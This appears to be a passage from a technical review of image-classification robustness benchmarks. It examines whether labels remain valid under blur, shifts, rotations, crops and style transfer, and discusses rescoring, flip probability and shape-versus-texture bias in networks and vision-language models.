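Multi-object photographs cause a different problem, because their labels can become less suitable as the corruption gets stronger. In the picket-fence photograph, a strong blur could merge the slats with the background but leave the gown easy to recognise. If a model answers "fence" for the clean photograph and "gown" for the blurred one, it has correctly described what is still visible, but the benchmark records a loss of robustness.

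The photographs most at risk of losing their label are those where it refers to a minor object. In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object photographs that Tsipras and colleagues found, or 6.5% of their whole sample, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. The main object is not always the largest, so this is only a rough guide to how many photographs have a labelled object that a blur could hide while leaving others visible.

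Tests of object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, support the idea that small objects disappear first. In *Robust Onion* (2026), detectors were more robust to noise on objects of at least 96 by 96 pixels than on objects of at most 32 by 32. They were also less robust on images containing more than three objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) tested classifiers under 14 corruptions, on whole photographs and on crops around the labelled object. The classifiers were more robust on the crops for nearly all of 113 categories. Cropping both removes competing objects and enlarges the labelled one, so the result does not show which change matters more.

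*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on increasingly severe random crops. In the 50 classes that suffered most, average accuracy fell by 5% when scored against the original labels but by only 1% when scored against ReaL, so most of the apparent drop came from valid answers that the original labels counted as wrong. The severe crops were applied to the training images and not the test images, so the same proportion may not hold for ImageNet-C.

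Multi-label scoring counts an answer as correct if it matches any valid label for the photograph. It would give the model credit for "gown", but it would still accept "picket fence" after the blur had hidden the fence, because labels copied from the clean photograph describe the original scene. A fully fair score would require people to list what they can still see in each altered version.

### Has anyone rescored ImageNet-C?

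No one appears to have published ImageNet-C results rescored with multi-label annotations, although the labels have been public since 2020 and the scoring formula would need only a small change. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) both use ReaL and ImageNet-C, but as separate tests.

The closest substitute is Guo's audit of *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), a collection of images that the model CLIP could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. Guo traced 5,646 of these images to ImageNet's validation set, 1,095 of them as corrupted copies. ReImageNet's annotators had found none of the accepted classes in 28.1% of the corrupted copies and 33.5% of the unchanged ones, while Guo counts 11.1% for the validation set as a whole. Both shares are much higher because a wrong label is one of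 the main reasons a good model keeps failing on an image, so the 28.1% is not an estimate for ImageNet-C. Corruption is another reason for failure, which may explain why the corrupted copies have a smaller share of wrong labels than the unchanged ones.

Guo then rescored 103 models on the traced images, corrupted and unchanged together. Adding ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, but wrong original labels still counted as correct. Guo also applied a stricter rule that accepts only the classes the annotators found and leaves out images with no ImageNet object. Under this rule, the same model went from 64.3% to 65.3%. About a quarter of its former errors became correct, but 13% of its former correct answers became errors because they named objects that weren't in the image. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

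Rescoring also reduces the measured accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by ImageNet's procedure. Even for the best models, top-1 accuracy is about 11 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original set. With Shankar and colleagues' multi-label annotations, the drop is 5 to 8 points. Five trained people scored within one point of their accuracy on the original set, so the remaining drop reflects a real weakness of the models. Some of the difference may arise because ImageNetV2 has more multi-object photographs. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that they make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 and 16% of ImageNet, but these figures come from two audits that used different methods. In a smaller sample that Shankar and colleagues annotated, the shares were 34.4% and 30.0%.

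These results suggest that multi-label scoring would raise ImageNet-C accuracies and probably shrink some of the accuracy drops, but change rankings little. The effect on each corruption is harder to predict, since blur and noise may hide small objects far more than brightness changes do.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Labelling the degraded photographs directly avoids copied labels. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, CVPR 2023) presented VizWiz-Classification, a test set labelled this way. It contains 8,900 photographs that blind people took with their phones to find out what was in front of them. Many are blurred, badly framed or rotated, and no clean versions exist.

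Workers saw each photograph with a list of possible objects, drawn mainly from earlier captions, and ticked all that were present. A label usually required at least two of three workers to agree, so an object that nobody could make out would normally get no label. This keeps most unreadable items out of the test. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari also excluded ambiguous classes and dog and cat breeds, which left 200 classes. About 36% of the photographs have more than one label, and a model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of them.

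All 100 models tested did worse on flawed photographs than on clean ones, by 6.7 to 12.8 percentage points. So accuracy still falls with image quality when people have labelled the objects they can see and a model is correct if it names any of them. The true gap could be larger because the two groups overlap. Two votes out of five were enough to mark a photograph as clean or as flawed, and the published counts imply that at least 1,995 photographs are in both groups.

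The two groups also contain different photographs, so the flawed ones may show harder objects or more cluttered rooms. ImageNet-C avoids this problem by comparing each photograph with its own corrupted versions. Its corruptions could be applied only to photographs that contain just the labelled object according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. This would keep the comparison within each photograph and remove most of the inherited errors, though people would still need to check whether the object remains visible.

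## Small shifts, rotations and crops as tests of invariance

Shifting, turning or cropping a photograph hardly degrades its pixels, but it can push the labelled object out of the frame, and for a few labels it changes the right answer. Researchers use small versions of these alterations to test invariance. A model f is invariant to a transformation T if, for every image x,

f(T(x)) = f(x).

ImageNet-C's scoring formula compares the model's answer with a label, whereas this formula compares it with the model's own answer to the unaltered image.

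Invariance is desirable only if the right answer stays the same. Moving a picture of a truck by three pixels doesn't change its label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, and a model that still answers "6" is wrong. *RotBench* (2025) tests only questions whose answers should change. It shows a model each picture rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the model has to identify the rotation. A perfectly invariant model would give the same answer every time and be right 25% of the time.

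### One-pixel shifts

Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position, so their designers expected them to tolerate shifts. Azulay and Weiss tested this on six networks and 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018). In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, scaled it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In others, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels, placed it in a larger frame, and either moved it by one pixel or enlarged it to 101.

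The network's top predicted class changed almost 30% of the time in the worst cases, but the rate depended heavily on the test and on how the network had been trained. One ResNet-50's prediction changed for 14% of the moved squares and 29% of the shrunken photographs on a black background. For another ResNet-50, from a different software library, the rates were 6% and 20%.

Azulay and Weiss judged that nobody could see the difference between the two pictures in a pair. They also judged that the objects were as recognisable as in the original photographs, which is doubtful for dog breeds because shrinking a photograph to 100 pixels removes fine detail. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because both pictures in a pair have lost the same detail.

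### Why one pixel matters to a network

Networks save computation by repeatedly discarding some of their intermediate values, for example by keeping only every second one. Suppose a network keeps the values at even-numbered positions, and a filter responds to a dog's eye at only one position, which is even. The network keeps that response, but if the photograph shifts by one pixel, the response moves to an odd position and the network discards it.

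The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur the values before discarding any, which spreads each response to its neighbours. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added this blurring to several common networks, which improved both their ImageNet accuracy and their stability. But when Azulay and Weiss tested these networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers.

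A small example of theirs shows why blurring is not enough. It uses a row of zeros with a single 1, and a copy with the 1 moved by one place. Blurring both rows and discarding every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so a network that sums its responses gives the same output for each. But networks also contain nonlinear steps. If the next step sets every value of 5 or less to zero, the rows become (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0), and the shift changes the sum.

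Training on shifted copies of photographs helps less than one might expect, because photographers tend to frame the same kind of subject in similar ways. Nearly all of ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the middle. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift had little effect on networks' answers for photographs that closely resembled the training images, but changed the answers up to about 30% of the time for the least typical photographs.

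Later designs address the discarding step more thoroughly. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses the picture's content to choose which values the network keeps, and reports 100% consistency under shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also corrects the nonlinear steps, which extends the guarantee to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. These guarantees hold for cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a real camera turns slightly, those pixels disappear and a new part of the scene comes into view.

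### Current classifiers under realistic shifts

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a turning camera by moving a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel photograph. They used only photographs in which the labelled object remained fully visible in every window, so the label stayed correct and a missing object cannot explain a changed prediction.

| Model | Answers changed by a random one-pixel shift | Photographs with at least one harmful one-pixel shift | Photographs with at least one harmful shift of up to nine pixels |
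|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Alias-free convnet | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

A shift is "harmful" here if it changes the model's answer, whether or not the first answer was right. DINOv2, which was trained on far more images than ResNet-50, is more stable but not invariant. The alias-free network is the most stable in the table, although its guarantee does not cover these shifts.

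*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) applied the same idea to vision transformers, the type of network most large image models now use. Random cyclic shifts by whole pixels changed 8.6% of the answers from XCiT-Small, an ordinary transformer, and 0.5% of the answers from the alias-free version. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 82.0% and 81.8%.

Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every smaller window within the picture, and the model receives only the highest-scoring one. If the picture moves by a pixel, the rule usually picks the same window. With this method, random one-pixel shifts changed only 0.5% of DINOv2's answers, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. One of the rules they tried was a filter of random numbers, which is unrelated to the object's location. The rule can therefore keep choosing a window that cuts off part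 of the object, and the model's answers will then be consistent for the wrong reason.

### Searching for the worst rotation and shift

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about a tenth of the photograph's width and height. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per photograph. A photograph counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every combination. They then repeated the test on a "black canvas", with enough black border around each photograph that no part of it could leave the frame.

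| ResNet-50's accuracy on | Ordinary photographs | Photographs on a black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| One random rotation and shift | 63.4% | 46.6% |
| The worst of 10 random combinations | 47.8% | 29.5% |
| The worst of all 775 combinations | 31.4% | 15.4% |

The black canvas matters because a worst-case score is very sensitive to invalid items. Suppose that, for 2% of the photographs, exactly one of the 775 combinations pushes the object out of the frame. This could lower the worst-case score by two percentage points, but would lower the average over all combinations by less than 0.003 points. Accuracy fell even further when nothing could leave the frame, so lost pixels cannot be the main cause of the drop.

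The 30-degree limit also keeps a handwritten 6 from becoming a 9. An ordinary network's accuracy on digits fell from 99.3% to 26.0% under the full search. Networks trained on rotated and shifted digits still scored between 95.8% and 97.9%, so nearly all the digits must have remained readable at every setting, at least to a trained model. This kind of training worked less well on ImageNet, where the best result was 56%. That network was trained on the worst of ten random versions of each photograph, and its predictions on several versions of each test image were combined by vote.

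### ImageNet-P and flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, along with ImageNet-C. ImageNet-P turns each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames that change gradually. The ten kinds of change are two types of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways movement, rotation, tilt and scaling. In the movement sequences, the picture slides from right to left by one pixel per frame.

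The flip probability (FP) is the share of steps at which the model changes its first choice. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = (number of steps at which f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)) ÷ (m × (n − 1)).

Here xⱼ is frame j of a sequence. Noise doesn't build up from frame to frame, so for the noise sequences the formula compares each frame with the clean first frame instead. In 2019, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on scaling. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each of the ten flip probabilities by AlexNet's and average the ratios, as in the mCE. Lower is better on this measure, and ResNet-50 scored 58.0% while the larger ResNeXt-101 scored 43.2%.

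Flip probability is calculated without labels, so inherited label errors cannot distort it. If a sidewinder is labeled "horned viper" in ImageNet, a model that predicts "sidewinder" in every frame still gets a perfect score. A model that predicts "goldfish" in every frame also gets a perfect score, because flip probability measures consistency rather than accuracy.

Stable mistakes like this are common. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about photographs and slightly altered versions of them. For 71% of the questions, no alteration changed the model's answer, and 88% of these stable answers were right. The model therefore gave stable wrong answers to about 8.5% of the questions. It got 21% wrong overall, so a test that counts only changed answers would miss about two fifths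 of its errors.

Flip probability also counts correct changes of answer as flips. Over 31 frames, a sliding picture moves 30 pixels, or 13% of the width of a 224-pixel frame. If a small object at the left edge leaves the frame, a model should stop naming it. That change adds one flip in 30 steps, or 3.3 percentage points, to the sequence's score, just as a mistake would.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

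Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but small model. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of altered pictures that changed the model's answer, and the second is the share of original pictures with at least one altered version that changed it.

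| Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8% / 19% | 7% / 17% | 6% / 17% |
| Added border or slight crop | 8% / 18% | 7% / 17% | 7% / 17% |
| Scaling | 8% / 8% | 6% / 6% | 8% / 8% |
| Rotation | 8% / 15% | 8% / 16% | 12% / 17% |

The two studies used different questions, so small differences between their figures mean little. Rosenfeld and colleagues made eight versions of each picture, shifted by up to 16 pixels in either direction. GPT-4o's answer changed at least once for 19% of the pictures. If each version had an independent 8% chance of changing the answer, that figure would be about 49%, so the changes are concentrated in certain pictures. Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

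Altering an image can also correct a model's mistake. In Wani and colleagues' tests, shifts turned 694 right answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy barely changed because the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out. Flip probability counts both kinds without distinguishing between them.

The answers to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on the picture's orientation. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated these questions from the rest. Rotation changed the answers to the orientation-dependent questions more often, as it should, but it also changed many answers that should not depend on orientation.

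### How well people recognise turned objects

People can usually name an object in an unusual position, but they take longer. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites a 1985 experiment by Jolicoeur in which the time needed to recognise everyday objects rose in proportion to their angle from upright. This result fits poorly with the theories, described in *Interpreting the orientation of objects*, that people recognise objects by features and relations that stay the same from every viewpoint.

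*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* measured how limited viewing time affects recognition. People correctly named nearly all the rotated objects with unlimited time, 88.4% with 150 milliseconds, and 69.8% with 40 milliseconds. A benchmark maker who checked such pictures with very brief displays might therefore wrongly discard almost a third of them.

People's mistakes at 40 milliseconds also differed from those of the networks. According to the study, people relied more on an object's structure, and networks more on its details.

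### How small a crop people can recognise

Cropping removes part of the picture, so extra viewing time may not help. In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can still recognise. They started with ten greyscale pictures, each showing an object of a different class, and made five slightly reduced versions of each by cropping it or lowering its resolution. If people recognised a version, the researchers reduced it again in the same five ways.

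About 14,000 people took part online, with unlimited viewing time. Each saw only one piece of each picture. There were 3,553 pieces, with an average of about 39 answers for each. A piece counted as minimal if at least half of the viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised any of its five reduced versions.

Between a minimal piece and its least recognisable reduced version, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 57 percentage points on average. This figure exaggerates the effect of a typical small crop, because it takes the worst of five reductions and the researchers searched for pieces at the edge of recognition. Ullman and colleagues point out that the same loss would matter little in a picture of the whole object, because other parts also identify it. But a crop can lose its label even when it shows almost the same pixels as one that keeps it, so no fixed share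 of an object guarantees that people can still name it.

Computer vision programs did not show the same drop. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports that the difference in recognition on the crops Ullman and colleagues compared was 71 points for people and 14 for the programs. However, those crops were selected using human answers, so the programs were tested for a drop where human recognition drops.

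### Random crops in training

Crops also affect labels during training. The usual procedure shows the network a different random crop of each photograph every time but keeps the photograph's original label. *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) lists the standard settings, in which the crop covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and has an aspect ratio between 3:4 and 4:3.

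To see what this does to a label, take a square photograph 400 pixels wide with a street sign 100 pixels wide and high in the top left corner. For simplicity, let all crops be square. A crop that covers a quarter of the area is 200 pixels wide, so its left edge can be anywhere from 0 to 200 pixels from the left of the photograph, and its top edge anywhere from 0 to 200 pixels from the top. Call these distances a and b. If both are below 100, the share of the sign that remains is

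(1 − a ÷ 100) × (1 − b ÷ 100).

Otherwise the sign is gone. The share is at least one half for 3.8% of all possible positions. Averaging over every crop size, with each area from 8% to 100% equally likely, gives the last column of this table:

| Share of crops that keep at least half of the sign | Crop covers 8% of the photograph | 25% | 64% | 81% | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in the corner | 2% | 4% | 24% | 85% | 34% |
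| Sign in the middle | 11% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 89% |

About 31% of the crops miss the sign in the corner completely, compared with 1.5% for the sign in the middle. Cropping is therefore much less likely to invalidate the label when the object is centred.

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Re-labeling ImageNet*, measured this on real photographs by drawing 100 random crops from each of the 50,000 validation images. Of these crops, 8% did not overlap the box around the labelled object. This is well below the figure for the sign in the corner, as expected, since ImageNet's objects are often large and central.

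Yun and colleagues also report that only 23.5% of the crops had an "intersection over union" above 50% with the object's box. This measure divides the area the crop and the box share by the total area they cover. It is a poor guide to whether the label still holds, because it also falls when the crop is much larger than the object. For example, the entire street-sign photograph contains the whole sign but scores only 6%.

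To repair the labels, Yun and colleagues had a stronger model predict which classes were visible in each part of a photograph, then trained a ResNet-50 with labels that matched each crop. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9%. A single machine-made label for the whole photograph brought no gain, but a single label for each crop raised accuracy to 78.4%, so matching labels to crops produced most of the improvement even without allowing several labels. *DeiT III* (2022) instead used less aggressive crops when training on a larger version of ImageNet. These crops are more likely to contain the labelled object, and accuracy improved.

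Testing usually involves a crop too. The standard procedure scales the photograph's shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224 square. This discards 23% of a square photograph and 43% of a 4:3 photograph, so the crop can remove an object near the edge before a benchmark applies any shift.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* avoids this by cropping tightly around each object its annotators marked and giving each of the 96,051 crops that object's label. The crops cover 33% of the photograph on average. Accuracy fell by 33.5% for EVA-02 and 32.3% for DINOv3, and by much less for vision-language models. Wider crops that still contained only one marked object recovered about 10%. The annotators saw the whole photograph when they chose the labels, so some of the smallest crops may be hard for people as well.

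## Stylized, drawn and conflicting-cue images

Style transfer repaints an object without moving it, so a photographed lemur keeps its outline but takes on the brushwork of a painting. The label remains correct only if people can still identify the class from the features that style transfer preserves.

### How style transfer works

Style transfer combines the layout of one picture with the surface of another. A fast method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), starts with a trained network that converts both pictures into feature maps. Each map records how strongly one filter responds at every place in the picture. For each map, the method calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the responses, and gives the photograph's responses x the mean and spread of the painting's:

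x′ = σ(painting) × (x − μ(photograph)) ÷ σ(photograph) + μ(painting).

A second network turns the new maps back into a picture.

Suppose a filter responds with 2 at one place in the photograph and 6 at another, so the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. If the painting's responses have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the photograph's responses become 9 and 11. The second place still has the stronger response, so the layout is kept, but the mean and standard deviation now match the painting's.

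A slower method repeatedly adjusts a picture's pixels until its layout matches one image and its style matches another. It describes style by multiplying the responses of each pair of filters at every location, then adding up the products across the image. These sums record which patterns occur together but not where they occur.

### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) created Stylized-ImageNet in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used AdaIN to render every ImageNet photograph once in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Each stylized picture keeps the label of its content image, the photograph that supplied the layout. The painting's style replaces the photograph's local texture and usually changes its colours too.

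None of the paper's nine human experiments used the stylized pictures, so its evidence that the labels survive stylization comes from networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs has the right label among its top five choices for only 16.4% of the stylized pictures. One trained on stylized pictures reaches 79.0%, so missing information cannot explain most of the first network's errors. The same architecture reaches 92.9% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs. The gap between 79.0% and 92.9% may reflect lost information or a harder task.

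Stylization does remove most of an image's original local texture. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels. It scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs but 10.0% when trained and tested on stylized ones.

Top-5 accuracy is lenient where texture matters most. ImageNet has separate classes for the cheetah, leopard, snow leopard and jaguar, which differ largely in their coats. A network that can tell only that an image shows a big cat could list all four among its five guesses and be counted correct.

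Researchers have used Stylized-ImageNet mainly for training. Training a ResNet-50 on stylized and ordinary pictures together lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. Training on stylized pictures alone gave 77.3%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Cue-conflict images

A cue-conflict image takes its texture from a second class, such as elephant skin on a cat, instead of from a painting, which has no ImageNet class. Geirhos and colleagues made these images with the slower style-transfer method from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur, while a manufactured object's showed many of the objects together, such as bottles side by side. The researchers replaced a source picture if any of four networks misclassified it, because a texture that a network cannot recognise on its own would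 be useless in a conflict.

The researchers used 16 categories and made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same category, so the analysis covers the other 1,200.

Ten people then did a forced-choice task with all 1,280 images. The instructions told them to click on the category they saw, to guess if unsure, and that "There is no right or wrong answer". This is fair, because a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin has two defensible labels. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, likewise point out that either label would be correct given the information in the image. The test therefore measures which cue an observer prefers, and a texture answer is not a mistake.

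The usual summary is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. Shape bias also differs widely between classes, which the average does not show. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found this for several kinds of model.

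### What the formula leaves out

The formula drops every answer that matches neither cue. This example uses the 1,200 conflicting images:

| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | Answers that match either cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 720 | 240 | 240 | 75% | 80% |
| Model B | 180 | 60 | 960 | 75% | 20% |
| Random guessing among 16 categories | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% | 12.5% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, although B names neither cue in four out of five images. Random guessing scores 50%, which would make it look more sensitive to shape than an ordinary ResNet-50. A model can also raise its score without getting better at recognising shapes. If two thirds of A's texture answers were replaced by answers matching neither cue, its shape bias would rise to 90%.

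The measured shape bias also depends on the list of permitted answers. The test considers only its own 16 categories, even for a network that normally chooses among 1,000 classes. If the network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, the test records "cat" because rabbits are not on the list. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all classes allowed, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. With the short list, the figures were 20% and 30%. These averages imply that the short list raises the shape bias from about 16% to 40%. One justification for the short list is that the people in the experiment also had only 16 icons to choose from.

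### How visible each cue is

A preference for shape or texture is meaningful only if the observer can recognise both. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. In some images, though, the shape is unrecognisable, such as a keyboard hidden by elephant-skin texture.

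This imbalance probably inflates the human shape bias but cannot account for all of it. If people named whichever cue they could recognise, in proportion to these two figures, their shape bias would be 78 ÷ (78 + 42), or 65%, far below the observed 95.9%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different procedures.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people to ignore the shapes and click on the textures, but they still often chose the shape. The researchers concluded that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. Some participants may instead have been unable to identify the texture because it was poorly visible.

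*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three further objections. The "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline, as in an image filled with bottles. It also covers the background, so the texture class takes up more of the picture than the shape class. And the icons participants clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose shape when they were unsure.

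### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced cue conflict with a test in which each picture has only one right answer. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They weakened texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

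Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each. They chose from written category names instead of icons, and could also click "not clear". The table gives accuracy as a share of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

| | Shape, 3 × 3 shuffle | Shape, 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
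| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The human row indicates which changes preserve the label. Removing colour or smoothing texture hardly affects people's ability to name these 16 broad categories. The 6 × 6 shuffle lowers their accuracy by about a quarter, so a sizeable share of the shuffled pictures are unrecognizable, at least in a fifth of a second. ResNet-50's accuracy falls much further, but this is still mostly the model's own failure, since people could recognize most of the pictures it missed.

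Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply destroy more information about the category than smoothing does. A larger drop in accuracy would then reveal nothing about which cue the network uses. Their remedy is to estimate the damage separately. They describe each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

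SDI = 1 − J(altered) ÷ J(clean),

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If an alteration lowers J from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues then compared blur, which weakens texture, with image warping, which distorts shape. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

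The choice of filter may explain part of the disagreement. On one measure of edge preservation, where 1 means no change, Burgert and colleagues' smoothing scores 0.86 and Jiang and colleagues' blur scores 0.57. Blur therefore damages shape as well as texture, and some of the drop in accuracy may be due to lost outlines. The SDI also has a weakness, because Jiang and colleagues fitted their measure of category separation to the same 800 clean photographs that serve as the reference, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few pictures, some of the separation measured on the clean photographs probably arises by chance. They also did not ask people to classify the altered pictures, so the SDI cannot show whether the labels still hold.

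Kim and colleagues rebuilt the test with new pictures. For ten classes that people recognize by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, they reduced each object to white contours on black. For ten classes that people recognize by texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs, they rearranged patches from inside the object. Each picture therefore has one label, which people identified for 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures.

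The score uses all 1,000 classes and gives partial credit. If the model ranks the right class third, the image earns 1/3. Kim and colleagues average these credits separately for shape and texture, so a model that is poor at both can no longer be mistaken for one that is good at both. By this measure, an ordinary ResNet-50 has almost no preference, with texture making up 49% of its combined score. On the original cue-conflict images, its texture preference was 77%. Because the new test uses different classes for shape and texture, it cannot show which cue a model would use for a cheetah if both were available.

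*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the texture constant instead. It uses sets of 16 square patches, made with an image generator, that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both, which would happen about 1% of the time with random guessing among the nine categories. Of two transformers with about 75% accuracy on ImageNet, one trained on ImageNet labels scored 24% and one trained on images and text scored 78%. Training on stylized images strongly raised the shape bias but barely changed this score. Much of the increase in shape bias may therefore come from ignoring texture rather than from better processing of how an object's parts fit together.

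### The case for the original test

Geirhos and colleagues had first tested silhouettes and line drawings, which people recognised much better than networks did. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a drawing merely because it looks so unlike a photograph. Style transfer makes the cues conflict while keeping the picture closer to a photograph. The researchers also acknowledged that a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

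A control experiment used silhouettes filled with textures instead of style-transferred images. Another 32 people again preferred shape, and the networks again preferred texture, though less strongly. This suggests that style transfer affects the size of the result but not its direction.

The 2018 paper attributed the texture bias to the ImageNet training data, not to the design of convolutional networks. It showed that the same ResNet-50 architecture relies more on shape than on texture after training on stylized pictures. Burgert and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks are not "inherently" biased toward texture is compatible with that explanation.

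Wichmann and Geirhos report that people still relied on shape far more than networks did when the group tested 52 networks in 2021, including some trained on images and text. Several newer networks relied on shape more than the older ones did, but still far less than people.

Both kinds of test can be right because they measure different things. A network may follow texture when the cues disagree and still lose more accuracy when shape is disrupted than when texture is. Suppression is the more useful test for label preservation because each image has a correct label, and people can be tested on whether they still recognize it.

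### Vision-language models

Gavrikov and colleagues tested various vision-language models on the cue-conflict images. When the models had to pick a category from a list, their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When they wrote a short caption instead, most scored in a similar range, with one outlier at 38.2%. These figures are well above ResNet-50's 22% but well below the 96% for humans.

The formula for shape bias excludes answers that match neither cue. For models that could do both tasks, the shape bias was slightly higher with captions (63.9% against 61.6%), but the share of answers that matched either cue fell from 78.9% to 71.0%. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the fall to captions too general to name any category.

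The wording of the question also changes the preference. Rewriting the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often the model named one of the two cues. This range makes sense for images with two defensible labels, because a prompt that asks for the texture determines which label is right.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, are now several generations old, and no one seems to have published comparable figures for the leading models of 2026. Newer work on training is consistent with the study's findings. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a cue-conflict version of Tiny ImageNet, image models trained with guidance from language rely more on shape than standard ones do.

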